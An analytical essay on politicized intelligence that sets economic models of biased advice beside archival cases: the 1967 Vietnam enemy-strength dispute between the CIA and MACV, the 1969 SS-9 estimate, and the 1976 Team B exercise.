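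In Morris's model, the boss's suspicion can also make biased advisers moderate their advice, and it helps the boss learn whom to trust. Whether these gains outweigh the loss of honest advice depends on the model's parameter values.

Other reputation models can produce the opposite behavior. *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) found conditions in which unbiased experts deliberately take the unpopular position to protect their reputations. *Yes-Men and No-Men* (Kim and Ryu) argues that people may defy an instruction to show that they have good information of their own. Concern for reputation can therefore explain both the analyst who always agrees and the one who always objects, so the theory is testable only once someone specifies what the analyst wants to be known for and what the boss already suspects.

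### Vaguer advice as interests diverge

In Prendergast's model the boss and the analyst don't disagree about what to do. Often they do, and economists use the term "cheap talk" for advice that costs nothing to give and that the listener can't verify. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much an informed adviser can credibly tell a decision maker with different preferences. They found that the adviser in effect divides the possible answers into ranges and reveals only which range contains the truth. (Their original proof contained some errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired in a corrigendum, but the theorem stands.)

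Suppose a hostile country's missile is equally likely to be ready at any time in the next ten years, and an analyst knows exactly when. The leader wants to have defenses in place on that date. The analyst, who is more anxious, wants them a year earlier. If the leader believed exact dates, the analyst would say "four years" when the truth was five. The leader would learn to add a year, the analyst would subtract more, and eventually the leader could learn nothing from exact dates.

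A vaguer statement can be credible. With these invented numbers, the analyst can say either "within seven years" or "later than seven years", and the leader plans for the middle of the range, 3.5 or 8.5 years. If the missile is really 7.5 years away, the analyst would like the leader to plan for 6.5. Lying would produce a plan for 3.5, which is further from 6.5 than the 8.5 that the truth produces, so the analyst tells the truth. No finer division into ranges works when the analyst wants the defenses a year early. If the analyst wanted them at least two and a half years early, even a division into two ranges would fail and the leader would learn nothing.

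In Crawford and Sobel's model, advice can be more informative when the adviser and the recipient have more similar preferences. This suggests that distrust over policy could make intelligence estimates vague as well as slanted. But an honest analyst with poor evidence also writes vague estimates, so vagueness is a weak sign of politicization.

The leader can also ignore the advice and do something else. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) shows that an adviser who values that alternative less than the leader does may recommend the project that will look better to the leader, even when another would be better for both of them. This makes the worry about Gates's advice to stay relevant more precise, because fear of being ignored can distort a recommendation without any threat of punishment.

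### What the models leave out

The analyst in Prendergast's model has no professional conscience. Hafalir and Menzies (2022), in *A Generalized Principal Agent Model With Lying Costs*, add a personal aversion to lying and find that if it is strong enough, the employer can offer the ideal contract. They also warn that widespread incentive contracts may lead workers to think that nobody trusts them, which could weaken this aversion and make the problem worse. Morris likewise notes that advisers who value truth for its own sake are more likely to distinguish themselves from biased ones. Since intelligence agencies train analysts to prize objectivity, a model without such norms probably overstates how much they slant their reports toward the boss's beliefs.

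These models also mostly leave out competition among advisers. A boss with two analysts could reward each for agreeing with the other, but as Overcoming Bias points out, they would then try to learn each other's answers. Separating them would help but would make teamwork harder. One reason to have rival agencies is that advisers with opposed interests might expose each other's omissions, though only if they haven't already settled on a common view.

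The boss may also learn the truth later and could then reward accuracy directly. But this isn't enough in Morris's model, where the truth comes out after every decision and advisers still hold back because the boss can't commit to rewarding accuracy and looks for signs of bias instead. McEntire (2024), in *Dysmemic Pressure*, proposes that distorted reporting lasts longer in slow work such as strategic planning than on trading desks, where mistakes show up quickly. Block (2001), writing in a journal of free-market economics, argues that governments are worst off because firms full of yes men tend to go bankrupt. That overstates how fast markets punish bad advice, but the analyst's posting and the president's term could easily both end before anyone can check a forecast about a missile five years away.

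Economists have also had trouble testing theories of this kind. Prendergast (1999) reviewed the evidence in *The Provision of Incentives in Firms* and concluded that people clearly respond to performance pay, but that researchers had made little progress in telling plausible theories apart. Laboratory tests can isolate the incentive to conform, but in real offices researchers knew least about workers whose output is hard to observe, such as intelligence analysts.

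## The archival record: counting the enemy in Vietnam

For most of 1967 the CIA and Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the American military headquarters in Saigon, argued about how many enemies the United States faced in South Vietnam. MACV insisted on a total below 300,000, while many CIA analysts thought it was closer to 500,000. A press leak, a congressional inquiry and a libel trial later exposed so many of the cables and drafts that historians can follow parts of the argument day by day.

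The most detailed official account is *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* (1998), which Harold Ford, a former CIA officer, wrote for the CIA. Ford could use the agency's files, but he mostly sided with its analysts, so it is worth checking his figures against the estimate that came out of the dispute, SNIE 14.3-67 of November 1967. (SNIE stands for Special National Intelligence Estimate.)

### Counting toward the crossover point

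The United States was fighting a war of attrition, trying to reach what commanders called the crossover point, when the enemy would lose troops faster than it could replace them. In mid-1967 the staff of General William Westmoreland, the MACV commander, predicted that this point would come soon.

The crossover would mean less if the enemy force was larger. In a hypothetical case where the enemy loses 10,000 people a month and replaces 8,000, a force of 300,000 would shrink by 8 percent in a year, but a force of 500,000 would shrink by less than 5 percent. If the extra 200,000 are part-timers who can move up into regular units, the crossover itself may also be further away.

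The choice of whom to count also affected how fast the enemy seemed to shrink. SNIE 14.3-67 acknowledged that the enemy dead included some militia members who weren't in its military total. Suppose 60,000 people die in a year, a third of them uncounted militia. The counted force has lost 40,000, but anyone who subtracts all the dead from the military total will think it lost 60,000. In *The 'Order of Battle' Problem* (1968), George Carver, who handled Vietnam for CIA director Richard Helms, objected to this kind of bookkeeping by MACV.

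The two sides roughly agreed on the number of regular troops, meaning the full-time soldiers of North Vietnam and of the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South. They disagreed on the number of support troops, of guerrillas who fought in small units around the villages, and of political cadres who ran the communist administration.

The most bitter dispute was over the militia. According to SNIE 14.3-67, the self-defense forces were part-timers of all ages who built bunkers and defended their villages. Many were women, and most were unarmed. Secret self-defense forces gathered intelligence in areas the Viet Cong didn't control. A third group, the Assault Youth, served full time and mainly moved supplies.

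MACV's list combined guerrillas and self-defense militia as 112,760 "irregulars". This number looked precise but was poorly sourced. A CIA paper on its origins traced it to late 1964, when MACV adopted the South Vietnamese army's figures, which produced a count of 103,573 early the next year. George Allen, one of the CIA's most experienced Vietnam analysts, called MACV's figure a "guesstimate" that his own team had made in early 1962.

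### Adams and the captured documents

Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, began studying Viet Cong manpower in 1966. American troops had started capturing enemy documents in large numbers the year before, and some of these contained the enemy's own strength figures. By September Adams thought MACV should at least double its count of irregulars. In December he finished a longer study, which put the irregulars at 250,000 to 300,000 and had 83 footnotes, mostly citing captured documents. That month he estimated the whole enemy force at 600,000.

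In a memo on the final drafts of the estimate, *Comments on the Current Drafts of the Introductory Note* (1967), Adams argued for raising the top of the range for guerrillas from 90,000 to at least 120,000. Captured papers put the number of guerrillas at 170,000 to 180,000 in early 1966. The drafters thought that only 70,000 to 90,000 remained, a fall of 47 to 59 percent even from the lower starting figure. But by the South Vietnamese government's count, the population under Viet Cong control had fallen by only 31 percent, and many of those who left were children and old people whom the guerrillas didn't normally recruit. If the guerrillas had declined in step with the population, about 117,000 would have remained.

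SNIE 14.3-67 answered that the early figure was "almost certainly exaggerated", because the Viet Cong sometimes counted other groups as guerrillas and their local reports were unreliable. It also argued that many guerrillas had died or moved up into regular units. This looks like an ordinary dispute over evidence, since Adams conceded that some Viet Cong officials might inflate their returns, and his newest source, which mentioned 150,000 guerrillas, was a lesson plan full of propaganda.

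Adams's colleagues had doubts too. In *Background Statement on Samuel A. Adams*, Walsh (1975) reported that his peers and superiors wanted considerably more research before the CIA challenged MACV decisively. The statement is hardly a neutral source, because Walsh was a senior CIA official, the agency was answering Adams's public accusations, and Carver had reviewed the text. But Ford also found that the CIA's estimates office never accepted Adams's highest totals.

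The doubts were about how much MACV's count understated enemy strength. Carver advised in January 1967 that the total should be raised, "perhaps doubled". A CIA paper of May 1967 suggested that the support troops, which MACV put at 25,000, might number 75,000 to 100,000, and that the political personnel, which MACV put at 39,000, might number well over twice that.

MACV's own analysts had also reached higher figures. Adams cited an unpublished MACV study that came to light in February 1967 and found 198,000 irregulars. The CIA's May paper cited MACV studies pointing to 190,000 to 200,000, while the official list still had about 113,000. Most cases lack a comparison between analysts' own findings and the official position. These studies come unusually close to providing one because they record what the analysts found before the figures had to serve as the command's position.

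### A ceiling of 300,000

In June 1967 Helms told the agencies that the count had become "the most important disagreement about the war" and that they had to settle it. An interim estimate that August, SNIE 14.3-1-67, gave figures only for regular troops. The draft of the main estimate gave a total of 431,000 to 491,000, including 120,000 militia.

General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, objected in a cable on August 20. He calculated that including the militia would bring the total to between 420,000 and 431,000, when MACV had been telling the press it was about 299,000. "We have been projecting an image of success", he wrote, warning that reporters would draw a gloomy and mistaken conclusion from the increase. He wanted the estimate to omit the militia entirely. Six days later Admiral Ulysses Grant Sharp, the American commander in the Pacific, went further and argued, according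 to a summary by the historian Edwin Moïse, that the estimate shouldn't even mention the militia, because a mention would let readers work out what the total would have been.

Jake Blood, in *Intelligence drama three act tragedy*, describes the two sides as close to agreement earlier in the year and traces the breakdown to a change of leadership in MACV intelligence. General Joseph McChristian, whose staff had produced some of the higher figures, left in 1967, and General Phillip Davidson replaced him. Rovner lists a sudden change of method midway through an estimate as a sign of politicization, although a new chief may also honestly disagree with his predecessor.

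Carver took a delegation to Saigon in September to negotiate. On September 10 he cabled Helms that MACV's officers were stonewalling, "obviously under orders". He concluded that Westmoreland must have given something "tantamount to direct order" to keep the total under 300,000, and that Robert Komer, a former White House aide who ran the pacification program, had encouraged it. The next day Komer lectured Carver for an hour on the image of progress and said that counting the irregulars would produce "a politically unacceptable total over 400,000".

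Such direct evidence of policy motives is rare. Abrams put in writing both the total he wanted to avoid and the headlines he feared. The cables show that senior commanders wanted to remove a category from an intelligence estimate, at least partly because of how they expected the public to react.

The documents don't include an order from Westmoreland setting a ceiling. Carver inferred one from the behavior of the officers he negotiated with. Statements by Colonel Gains Hawkins, who ran MACV's order-of-battle section, support his inference. By Allen's account, Hawkins told him in July that "our hands are tied" and that his staff had to stay within 300,000, though he personally agreed with the CIA's 500,000. Allen also recalled that Colonel Daniel Graham, who argued MACV's case in Saigon, admitted years later that he hadn't believed MACV's figure either. Allen's anger over the outcome of the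 dispute is a reason to treat his account with caution, but Hawkins later testified under oath that the ceiling was political.

### Why the CIA gave way

Carver reversed himself within days. By September 14 he and MACV had agreed on numbers for every category except the militia, which the estimate would describe only in words. In the table, MACV's old list comes from Carver's 1968 memo, and the other figures come from Walsh.

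| Category | MACV's old list | Washington draft, August 1967 | MACV's position, September | Final estimate, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular troops | 116,552 | 121,000 | 119,000 | 118,000 |
| Support troops | 25,753 | 40,000–60,000 | 29,000 | 35,000–40,000 |
| Guerrillas | 112,760 (with militia) | 60,000–100,000 | 65,000 | 70,000–90,000 |
| Militia | with guerrillas | 120,000 | no figure | no figure |
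| Political cadres | 39,175 | 90,000 | 85,000 | 75,000–85,000 |
| Sum | 294,240 | 431,000–491,000 | 298,000 | 298,000–333,000 |

Walsh denied that the delegation simply accepted the military's numbers, and he was partly right. MACV raised its figures for support troops and guerrillas, and the final subtotal for military forces fell within the range of the August draft. But the low end of the final figures adds up to 298,000, the same total MACV had started with. That is 133,000 fewer than the low end of the August draft, and militia account for 120,000 of the difference.

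It isn't clear whether Helms ordered Carver to give in. Adams, Komer and Helms's biographer Thomas Powers all said that Helms sent Carver a cable telling him to settle. Carver denied receiving any order, Helms had no memory of sending one, and Walsh's paper states that no such cable existed. In a surviving cable of September 13, Carver told Helms he had worked out a compromise, subject to Helms's agreement. This suggests that Carver devised the terms himself, though Helms had already made clear that he wanted a settlement. Helms said in 1992 that it "didn't mean a damn" which figures the two sides agreed on.

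The CIA was telling the White House and the military that bombing North Vietnam wasn't seriously hampering the enemy's war effort, and Powers thought Helms didn't want to fight over troop numbers as well. This matches Pillar's idea that agencies can resist pressure on only so many issues. Helms may have chosen well, since the bombing reports influenced Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, but readers of the estimate couldn't have known that its numbers reflected that choice.

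CIA officials other than Helms and Carver also accommodated the military. Ford found that some CIA officers in Saigon tended to defend MACV's ceiling because they worried that a much higher total would be politically embarrassing. William Hyland, who represented the CIA's estimates office on the delegation, reportedly told Adams that the particular numbers made little difference. When Adams complained, the head of that office, Abbot Smith, replied that Helms had accepted the military's figure and his staff had no choice.

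Hawkins worked for Westmoreland and believed he had an order. These CIA officers were in a different position because the CIA didn't answer to MACV. Helms could have published his analysts' figures and let the military record a dissent. He faced real pressure, but the surviving papers show him and Carver bargaining, not obeying a command to adopt particular numbers.

Allen described another compromise from that September, when Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, asked the CIA for a list of only favorable developments in the war. Carver's office refused, so Helms had another office write it and attached a note protesting that the list wasn't a true picture. Rostow removed the note before passing the list to President Johnson.

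### An estimate without a total

The finished estimate, SNIE 14.3-67, put the enemy's military force at "at least" 223,000 to 248,000 and the core of the political organization at 75,000 to 85,000. It did not add these together, on the grounds that a total would mislead because the groups had such different missions and skills. It described the whole organization as "of course considerably greater" than the military force. It also said the self-defense forces might have numbered 150,000 in early 1966, but gave no current figure.

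Ford makes the final numbers look lower than they were. He adds up only regular troops and guerrillas, reaching 208,000 at most, and finds a drop of nearly 100,000 from the total in the previous year's estimate. But that total also included support troops, which his sum leaves out. Ford also reports the earlier total as 285,000 to 305,000, whereas the conclusions of NIE 14.3-66 give 260,000 to 280,000.

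He has a better argument about presentation. The conclusions at the front of SNIE 14.3-67 give firm-looking figures for regular troops and guerrillas and describe enemy strength as declining. Readers learned only much further into the text that the agencies believed they had previously underestimated every group except the regulars.

MACV used the new categories to tell the press that enemy strength had fallen from 285,000 to 242,000. Walsh, who later defended the CIA against Adams, had objected strongly to an October draft of the announcement, according to Moïse's list of the surviving papers. He objected because the draft implied that the United States had overestimated the guerrillas, when its analysts believed they had underestimated them.

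There was a serious case for leaving out the militia. They were mostly unarmed and stayed near their villages, and the CIA accepted that they weren't part of the combat threat. Walsh also pointed out that an order of battle and an estimate follow different rules. An order of battle includes a unit only after prisoners or documents confirm it, so it tends to be low and out of date, while an estimate is meant to fill the gaps. Jack Smith, who headed CIA analysis at the time, thought insisting on the higher total would have been intellectually dishonest because the evidence was so "spongy".

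But weak evidence normally calls for a wide range rather than leaving a group out of the estimate. MACV had counted militia for years while the number was small. Adams also pointed out that a MACV draft study from September 1967, the month of the Saigon bargain, put the two self-defense groups at about 120,000. He considered those figures about as good as the others in the estimate and saw no analytical reason to exclude them. His objection is persuasive because MACV officers said the militia was impossible to count when their own headquarters had just counted it.

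### Tet and the revision

On January 30 and 31, 1968, during the Tet holiday, communist forces attacked 39 of South Vietnam's 44 provincial capitals, most of its other major cities, and the American embassy in Saigon. The scale of the offensive shocked Americans, who had heard for months that the enemy was weakening.

The low count doesn't fully explain the surprise. CIA officers in Saigon had warned in December that the enemy was preparing an all-out offensive, but Carver told Rostow that their assumptions looked questionable. Most of the agency's Vietnam analysts in Washington agreed with Carver because they expected Hanoi to continue a long war of attrition. Ford calls this expectation a preconception and cites no order that led to it. Still, the official postmortem acknowledged that estimates of enemy losses and recruitment had "degraded our image of the enemy", so the count may have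 made the warning easier to dismiss.

Both sides claimed that Tet had proved them right. Carver thought the enemy's failure to follow up the attacks showed that the agreed figures were about right. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote to the defense secretary that none of the prisoners MACV had questioned admitted to belonging to the militia, and that a large militia would have joined the offensive. (Wheeler (1968), in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*.) Neither point is strong evidence about people whose job was to stay home and dig bunkers, and prisoners had an obvious reason to deny membership. The CIA, for its part, complained in a February 1968 cable that MACV's list had omitted many of the units that took part in the attacks. But those were organized units, so their omission doesn't establish how many militia there were.

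The CIA soon abandoned the bargain. In March Carver sent Helms a new estimate of the enemy's pre-Tet strength, 515,000 to 600,000, and explained that it was higher mostly because it included people whom earlier estimates had left out, not because of new recruits. At a conference in April the CIA proposed 480,000 to 615,000, including 210,000 to 230,000 people in militia and similar groups, whom MACV still refused to count.

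Wheeler criticized the new figures by complaining that the CIA was using "essentially the same evidence" as in November, but his complaint also casts doubt on the old ones. If the evidence had barely changed, much of the jump came from the CIA's greater willingness to state its own view. Carver also cited several months of further research, which weakens this inference. Wheeler also wrote that accepting the higher strength was "contrary to our national interest" because of its effect on the public and on negotiations, so he still treated publicity as a reason for choosing a number.

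In a May 2 memo to Rostow, *Estimates of Enemy Strength in South Vietnam*, Helms (1968) reported that the agencies remained in "sharp disagreement" and recommended making the CIA's figures official. Later that month Adams filed a formal complaint about how the agency had handled the research. The CIA's inspector general and a board of its senior officials both rejected it, and he resigned in 1973.

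### Westmoreland v. CBS

Adams published his accusations in *Harper's* magazine in 1975, and in January 1982 CBS broadcast *The Uncounted Enemy*, a documentary based on them. Westmoreland sued CBS, several of its employees and Adams for libel. The trial opened in October 1984 and produced nearly 10,000 pages of transcript.

Hawkins and McChristian testified against Westmoreland, their former commander. According to Ford, they said that the 300,000 limit was artificial and politically motivated, and that the true number was almost certainly much higher. Davidson, Graham and Carver testified for Westmoreland.

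Westmoreland dropped the suit in February 1985, days after Hawkins testified and before the case reached the jury, so no court decided whether he had ordered his staff to hold the figures down. CBS paid him nothing and didn't retract the program, but it said in a joint statement that it had never meant to call him unpatriotic or disloyal.

Moïse, who reconstructed the dispute in *The Myths of Tet* (2017), thinks the documentary established fairly well that officers had deliberately distorted the estimates, and that it gave most of its airtime to the witnesses who described events accurately. But he faults it for suggesting that the distortion deceived Johnson. Rostow had told the president that the press might seize on the earlier underestimate, and the CIA had sent a total of about 500,000 to a senior State Department official in May 1967. The low total was more useful for persuading outsiders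 than for deceiving the president, as the oversell model would predict.

Moïse also rejects the political scientist James Wirtz's 1991 explanation that the dispute arose because organizations defined enemy combatants differently. Definitions did matter in counting the militia, but if they explained the whole dispute, pressure should not have affected categories that both sides agreed to count.

Several witnesses described that kind of pressure. According to Moïse's summaries of their affidavits, Marshall Lynn, who analyzed enemy supply units for MACV, was ordered to lower his estimates around the time of the Saigon conference. Norman House, an Army intelligence officer, was assigned to find evidence that the Viet Cong in one region were falling back to small-scale guerrilla war. He reported that the evidence didn't show this, and his superiors transferred him. In his next post he met pressure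 not to recognize new enemy units. Joseph Stumpf, a CIA analyst who went to Saigon in December 1967 to check MACV's recruitment figures, concluded that command pressure was forcing them down.

These witnesses gave their accounts some sixteen years later, in support of one side in a lawsuit, and Moïse admits that he is hardly unbiased, having written a book on the dispute. The later revision of the count of regular troops gives their accounts some support from outside the courtroom. In November 1967 every agency had agreed on 118,000, but by March 1968 the CIA thought there had been 142,000 that November. Some of that difference may be honest hindsight, because the fighting at Tet revealed units that nobody had listed. But a disagreement about whether to count villagers as soldiers can't explain why an officer would order an analyst to lower his count of supply troops.

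## Comparing cases: Vietnam in 1964 and 1967, and the Soviet missile estimates

The cables of 1967 show American commanders trying to keep a number out of an estimate. They don't explain why officials fought so hard over that number when, three years earlier, the same administration had ignored CIA papers that questioned the whole reason for the war. Comparing what changed between the two years could help explain the difference.

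Rovner compares six cases arranged in three pairs. For Vietnam he compares two similar situations with different outcomes, so anything else that differed is a possible cause. For the Soviet missile estimates he compares two very different presidents who did the same thing, so anything they had in common is a possible cause. Political scientists call these the method of difference and the method of agreement. Rovner also follows the order of events within each case, because two theories can predict the same outcome but at different times. He starts with a case that his oversell model should explain easily, then moves on to harder ones that a rival theory should explain better.

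### Ignoring bad news in 1964

In March 1964 President Johnson's administration adopted a secret policy paper that used the domino theory to justify American support for South Vietnam. According to the paper, if South Vietnam fell to communism, most of Southeast Asia would also fall or come to terms with the communists. Johnson had private doubts, and in late May he asked CIA director John McCone for an analysis of the theory.

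Sherman Kent's board replied on June 9 that the theory was mostly wrong. It judged that no country in the region, with the possible exception of Cambodia, was likely to fall quickly, and that American power in the Far East rested on island bases from the Philippines to Japan, not on the mainland. The board accepted that losing South Vietnam would hurt American credibility. Willard Matthias, one of its analysts, disputed even that in a separate paper. He reported that European allies thought Washington made too much of such conflicts, and wrote that the best it could hope for in South Vietnam was a "prolonged stalemate".

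Nobody pressed Kent or Matthias to change anything. Rovner found no mention of either paper in McCone's careful notes of his meetings with Johnson, or in the national security adviser's many memos to the president. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara later quoted the board in his memoirs, but only on credibility. When the *Chicago Tribune* obtained Matthias's paper in late August, the State Department gave copies to the other reporters, and coverage soon ended.

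Rovner's explanation is that Johnson had not publicly committed himself to any strategy and faced no significant opposition. He had promised only in general terms to resist communism. In an April Gallup poll, 63 percent of Americans said they paid little or no attention to Vietnam. In one week that month, about 100 of the 38,970 letters the White House received concerned the war. Johnson's approval rating stayed between 74 and 78 percent through the first half of the year.

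By 1967 President Johnson had publicly committed himself to a war of attrition, and he faced a skeptical Congress, rebels in his own party and a large antiwar movement. A higher estimate of enemy strength would have helped all three.

Personal closeness could also explain the change. McCone had little access to Johnson, while Richard Helms, the second director after him, had a regular seat at the president's Tuesday lunches. Rovner's best evidence against this explanation is a secret memo that Helms sent Johnson on September 11, 1967, while the CIA's delegation was still in Saigon haggling over troop numbers. Helms wrote that the risks of losing the war were "probably more limited and controllable" than most people had argued. He warned that the memo would be sensitive if its existence leaked, but it didn't leak, and Johnson didn't interfere with it.

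That memo makes a better comparison with the troop count than the official pair does, because the president, the CIA director and the month were the same, and the memo's conclusion was far more radical. The obvious difference is that the troop count was about to reach the press and the memo was not. The memo also counts against the idea that Johnson wanted emotional support, since telling a president that the consequences of losing his war would be manageable offers little. Johnson was also already agonizing in May 1964, when he asked an aide what Vietnam was worth to him.

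The official pair, Vietnam in 1964 and 1967, is less closely matched. The 1964 papers were broad arguments, one of which the president had requested. The 1967 dispute was over a count of enemy forces that the military had already given to reporters and was determined to protect. Rovner also writes that the White House forced the CIA to accept the lower count, but most of the pressure on record came from the military command in Saigon. The oversell model is about national leaders, so the generals' actions shouldn't count as full support for it.

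### The SS-9 and the deleted paragraph

Richard Nixon politicized intelligence even though he could have gone on ignoring estimates. He distrusted the CIA, disliked Helms and relied on his own staff for analysis.

On March 14, 1969, President Nixon announced Safeguard, a system of anti-missile batteries to protect America's Minuteman missile silos. He justified it by pointing to the SS-9, a very large missile that the Soviets were testing with three warheads. He also wanted to be able to trade Safeguard away in arms talks, but Congress had to fund it first.

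The danger from the SS-9 depended on how its three warheads behaved. In a simple cluster, warheads scatter around one target, which is of little use against separate concrete silos. If each warhead can be aimed at its own target, one missile can destroy several silos, and whoever shoots first may destroy most of the other side's missiles on the ground. An intermediate possibility was that Soviet engineers might time the release of each warhead so that all three landed in a triangle matching the spacing of neighboring silos.

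The administration publicly argued for the more threatening view of the SS-9. *Effect Of Nuclear Attack Estimated* (1969), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, carried a forecast by John Foster, the Pentagon's research chief, that the Soviets could have 500 SS-9s with three warheads each by 1975, and that possibly "fewer than 100" of more than 1,000 American missiles would survive an attack. In June, according to Time's *Busload of Megatons*, Nixon told reporters that the warheads' "footprints" happened to match the layout of Minuteman silos. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had already told senators there was "no question" that the Soviets wanted a first-strike capability, the ability to attack without suffering unacceptable retaliation.

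The intelligence agencies disagreed. Their October 1968 estimate, included in the State Department's *Soviet Strategic Attack Forces* (1968), had described the main Soviet aims as a stronger deterrent and an end to the American lead. They reaffirmed their view of the SS-9 in June 1969, and someone leaked it within days. The Press' *Soviet Nuclear Intentions* (1969) reported that they had ruled out both a Soviet capability and a specific Soviet intention to strike first for the foreseeable future.

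Senate opponents of Safeguard noticed the discrepancy between the estimates and Laird's statements. Rovner cites an April memo in which an aide warned Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that the two did "not altogether square." Kissinger set up a panel to review the disagreement. Its CIA members complained that his staff was trying to influence them, and its chairman replied that he had only asked hard questions, which an honest reviewer would also have done. Kissinger was blunter with Helms, asking him, according to a senior CIA official, whether he really meant to argue with the president and the secretary of defense.

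On August 6 the Senate split 50–50 on Safeguard, and the vice president broke the tie in its favor. In one paragraph of that year's draft estimate, due for approval on August 28, the analysts judged it "highly unlikely" that the Soviets would try for a first-strike capability. They reasoned that the cost would be prohibitive, that the Soviets would almost certainly think it impossible to build the necessary forces, and that the Soviets would expect the United States to detect and outmatch the effort.

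A Pentagon science adviser urged one of Helms's colleagues to have the paragraph removed, asking why Helms would pick a fight with Laird over speculation about Soviet motives. Then an assistant of Laird's told Helms that the paragraph contradicted the secretary's public position. Helms recalled in his memoirs that Laird then demanded the deletion himself. Helms deleted the paragraph, although he admitted that none of his analysts agreed with the Pentagon. In the final text, the agencies declined to estimate how far the buildup might go and wrote that Soviet marshals and political leaders would like "a substantial edge". The State Department's intelligence bureau restored the original judgment in a footnote.

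This is stronger evidence than anything in the two Vietnam cases, because the wording from before and after the intervention survives, and Helms himself described the demand. The timing is a slight problem for the oversell model, since the deletion came three weeks after the vote. Rovner answers that the Senate had funded only two of the twelve planned sites, so the administration still needed to justify the rest.

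It's harder to say what happened to the technical judgment about the warheads. Rovner writes that the CIA's specialists refused to change it. History News Network's *The Appalling Story of the Nixon Administration's Decision to Bully the CIA* goes further, saying that Helms wrote a memo in November 1970 to remind Kissinger that the CIA had been right. Smith (1970), a member of Kissinger's staff, forwarded that memo in *SS-9 Tests* with extracts from the 1968 and 1969 estimates, and the extracts are more cautious than either account suggests. In 1969 the agencies wrote that they could not tell with confidence whether the Soviets were developing a simple cluster of warheads or a system able to hit neighboring silos.

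The tests gave reasons for doubt. In all seven, the warheads had fallen without guidance after release, as in a simple cluster, but the release mechanism seemed more sophisticated than a simple cluster needed. The acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency and the intelligence chiefs of the Navy and Air Force thought the silo-killing version more plausible, though they conceded that the Soviets hadn't yet demonstrated the variations in pattern it would require. If the CIA had been firmer in June, the change might reflect pressure or a fair reading of the tests. The document therefore contains one judgment that Helms clearly altered under pressure and another where the text doesn't show whether pressure affected it. The one he clearly altered concerned the question with the weakest evidence, as one would expect if analysts under pressure concede only what they can't demonstrate.

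The three-warhead SS-9 entered service in 1971, but the Soviet Union did not definitively field independently targeted warheads on a long-range missile until 1975. The agencies had written in 1969 that an accurate system of that kind might not arrive until the mid-1970s. The Pentagon had assumed that half of the SS-9's warheads would soon land within a quarter of a nautical mile of their target, a figure it borrowed from the newest American missile. Later analyses put the distance at 0.72 to 1.06 miles, which would spread the warheads over at least eight times the area. The agencies' estimate of 0.5 to 0.75 miles also mostly overstated the missile's accuracy.

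The deleted judgment is harder to evaluate because it concerned what Soviet leaders would attempt. Critics of the CIA argued for the next several years that the continuing buildup showed what those leaders were attempting.

### Team B

The critics had a point about the numbers. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist at the University of Chicago, reviewed a decade of Pentagon forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers, which drew on the agencies' estimates. In 42 of 51 forecasts, the Soviets went on to deploy at least as many as the top of the range.

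In August 1975 a board of outside intelligence advisers, including Foster, the former Pentagon research chief, asked President Ford to let independent experts challenge the next Soviet estimate. CIA director William Colby objected that such a group could hardly produce a better assessment than the agencies, and Ford shelved the idea. Ford was pursuing détente, a relaxation of tensions with the Soviet Union that included arms control, and the existing estimate supported that policy. The agencies had described Soviet weapons research as a set of "hedges" and saw no conflict between it and détente.

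Then Ronald Reagan ran against Ford for the Republican nomination and attacked détente in every speech. Ford barely won New Hampshire, dropped the word "détente" in early March and put off arms talks. By mid-May Reagan led him 468 delegates to 318. On May 26 George H. W. Bush, who had replaced Colby in January, approved the exercise.

The outsiders became known as Team B. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on Soviet aims. Its members included Daniel Graham, by now a general, who while in Saigon had argued the military's case in the dispute over enemy numbers. The panel concluded that the Soviet Union was using détente as cover while it sought dominance, and might feel strong enough to provoke a direct confrontation by 1985. Rovner judges that Team B strongly influenced the estimate that followed, though he found no evidence that the White House told anyone to adopt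 its conclusions. Rumors that Bush ordered changes remain unsubstantiated. Team B can't account for the whole shift, because the head of Air Force intelligence was also pushing for a more pessimistic view from inside the regular drafting process.

Team B's own forecasts did badly. It expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had 235. It expected a large program of SS-16 mobile missiles, but the Soviets never deployed any. It thought they were testing beam weapons at a site that was for nuclear rocket engines. When it found no evidence of a new system for tracking submarines, it suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one.

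### Was Team B fair competition?

Pipes defended the exercise in a 1986 article, arguing that the CIA's analysts had assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear weapons as Americans did, as a means of preventing war. Analysts who assumed this would misread any buildup beyond what deterrence required, and would repeat the mistake every year because everyone who checked their work shared the assumption. Other defenders added that agencies rarely audit themselves well and that a standing estimate carries more authority than a new idea. On this view, the analysts who complained of politicization just disliked criticism.

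Wohlstetter's figures show that outside review was needed. An internal CIA study of ten years of estimates found that the record was fairly good overall but that analysts had failed to convey how determined the Soviets were to build up their forces.

Rovner replies that the problem lay in how the exercise worked. The outside experts were all known hawks, who spent much of their effort attacking old estimates and relied more on published writings than on the secret evidence they were cleared to see. The regular process already included competition, since the Air Force and the Defense Intelligence Agency openly dissented from the view that the Soviets wanted only rough parity. Team B also took the missile buildup as proof of aggression and Soviet interest in arms control as proof of deceit, so nothing the Soviets did could count against its reasoning.

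The choice of members seems to have decided the outcome. A competition meant to improve accuracy must be able to move the estimate in either direction, and this one could only move it toward a greater threat. Some of the criticisms could still be valid. Richard Lehman, a CIA officer who called the panel on Soviet aims "a team of howling right-wingers", thought the separate technical debate about air defenses had been useful.

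### Scoring the theories

| Explanation | Vietnam, 1964 and 1967 | Soviet estimates, 1969 and 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversell model | Fits | Fits 1969; predicts more direct pressure in 1976 than occurred |
| Personal closeness | Fits the two outcomes but not Helms's secret memo | Fails in 1969, when Nixon kept Helms at a distance |
| Organizational closeness | Not tested | Fails; pressure was weaker after a reform brought analysts closer |
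| Dependence | Not tested | Fails; pressure was weaker when the agencies most needed protection |
| Emotional support | Fails; Johnson was anxious in both years | Not tested |

The dependence explanation is weakest on timing. The CIA was most vulnerable in the fall of 1975, during televised Senate hearings on its illegal spying and covert operations. If presidents exploit an agency's weakness, Ford should have pressured the agency then, but that November he let Colby talk him out of the exercise.

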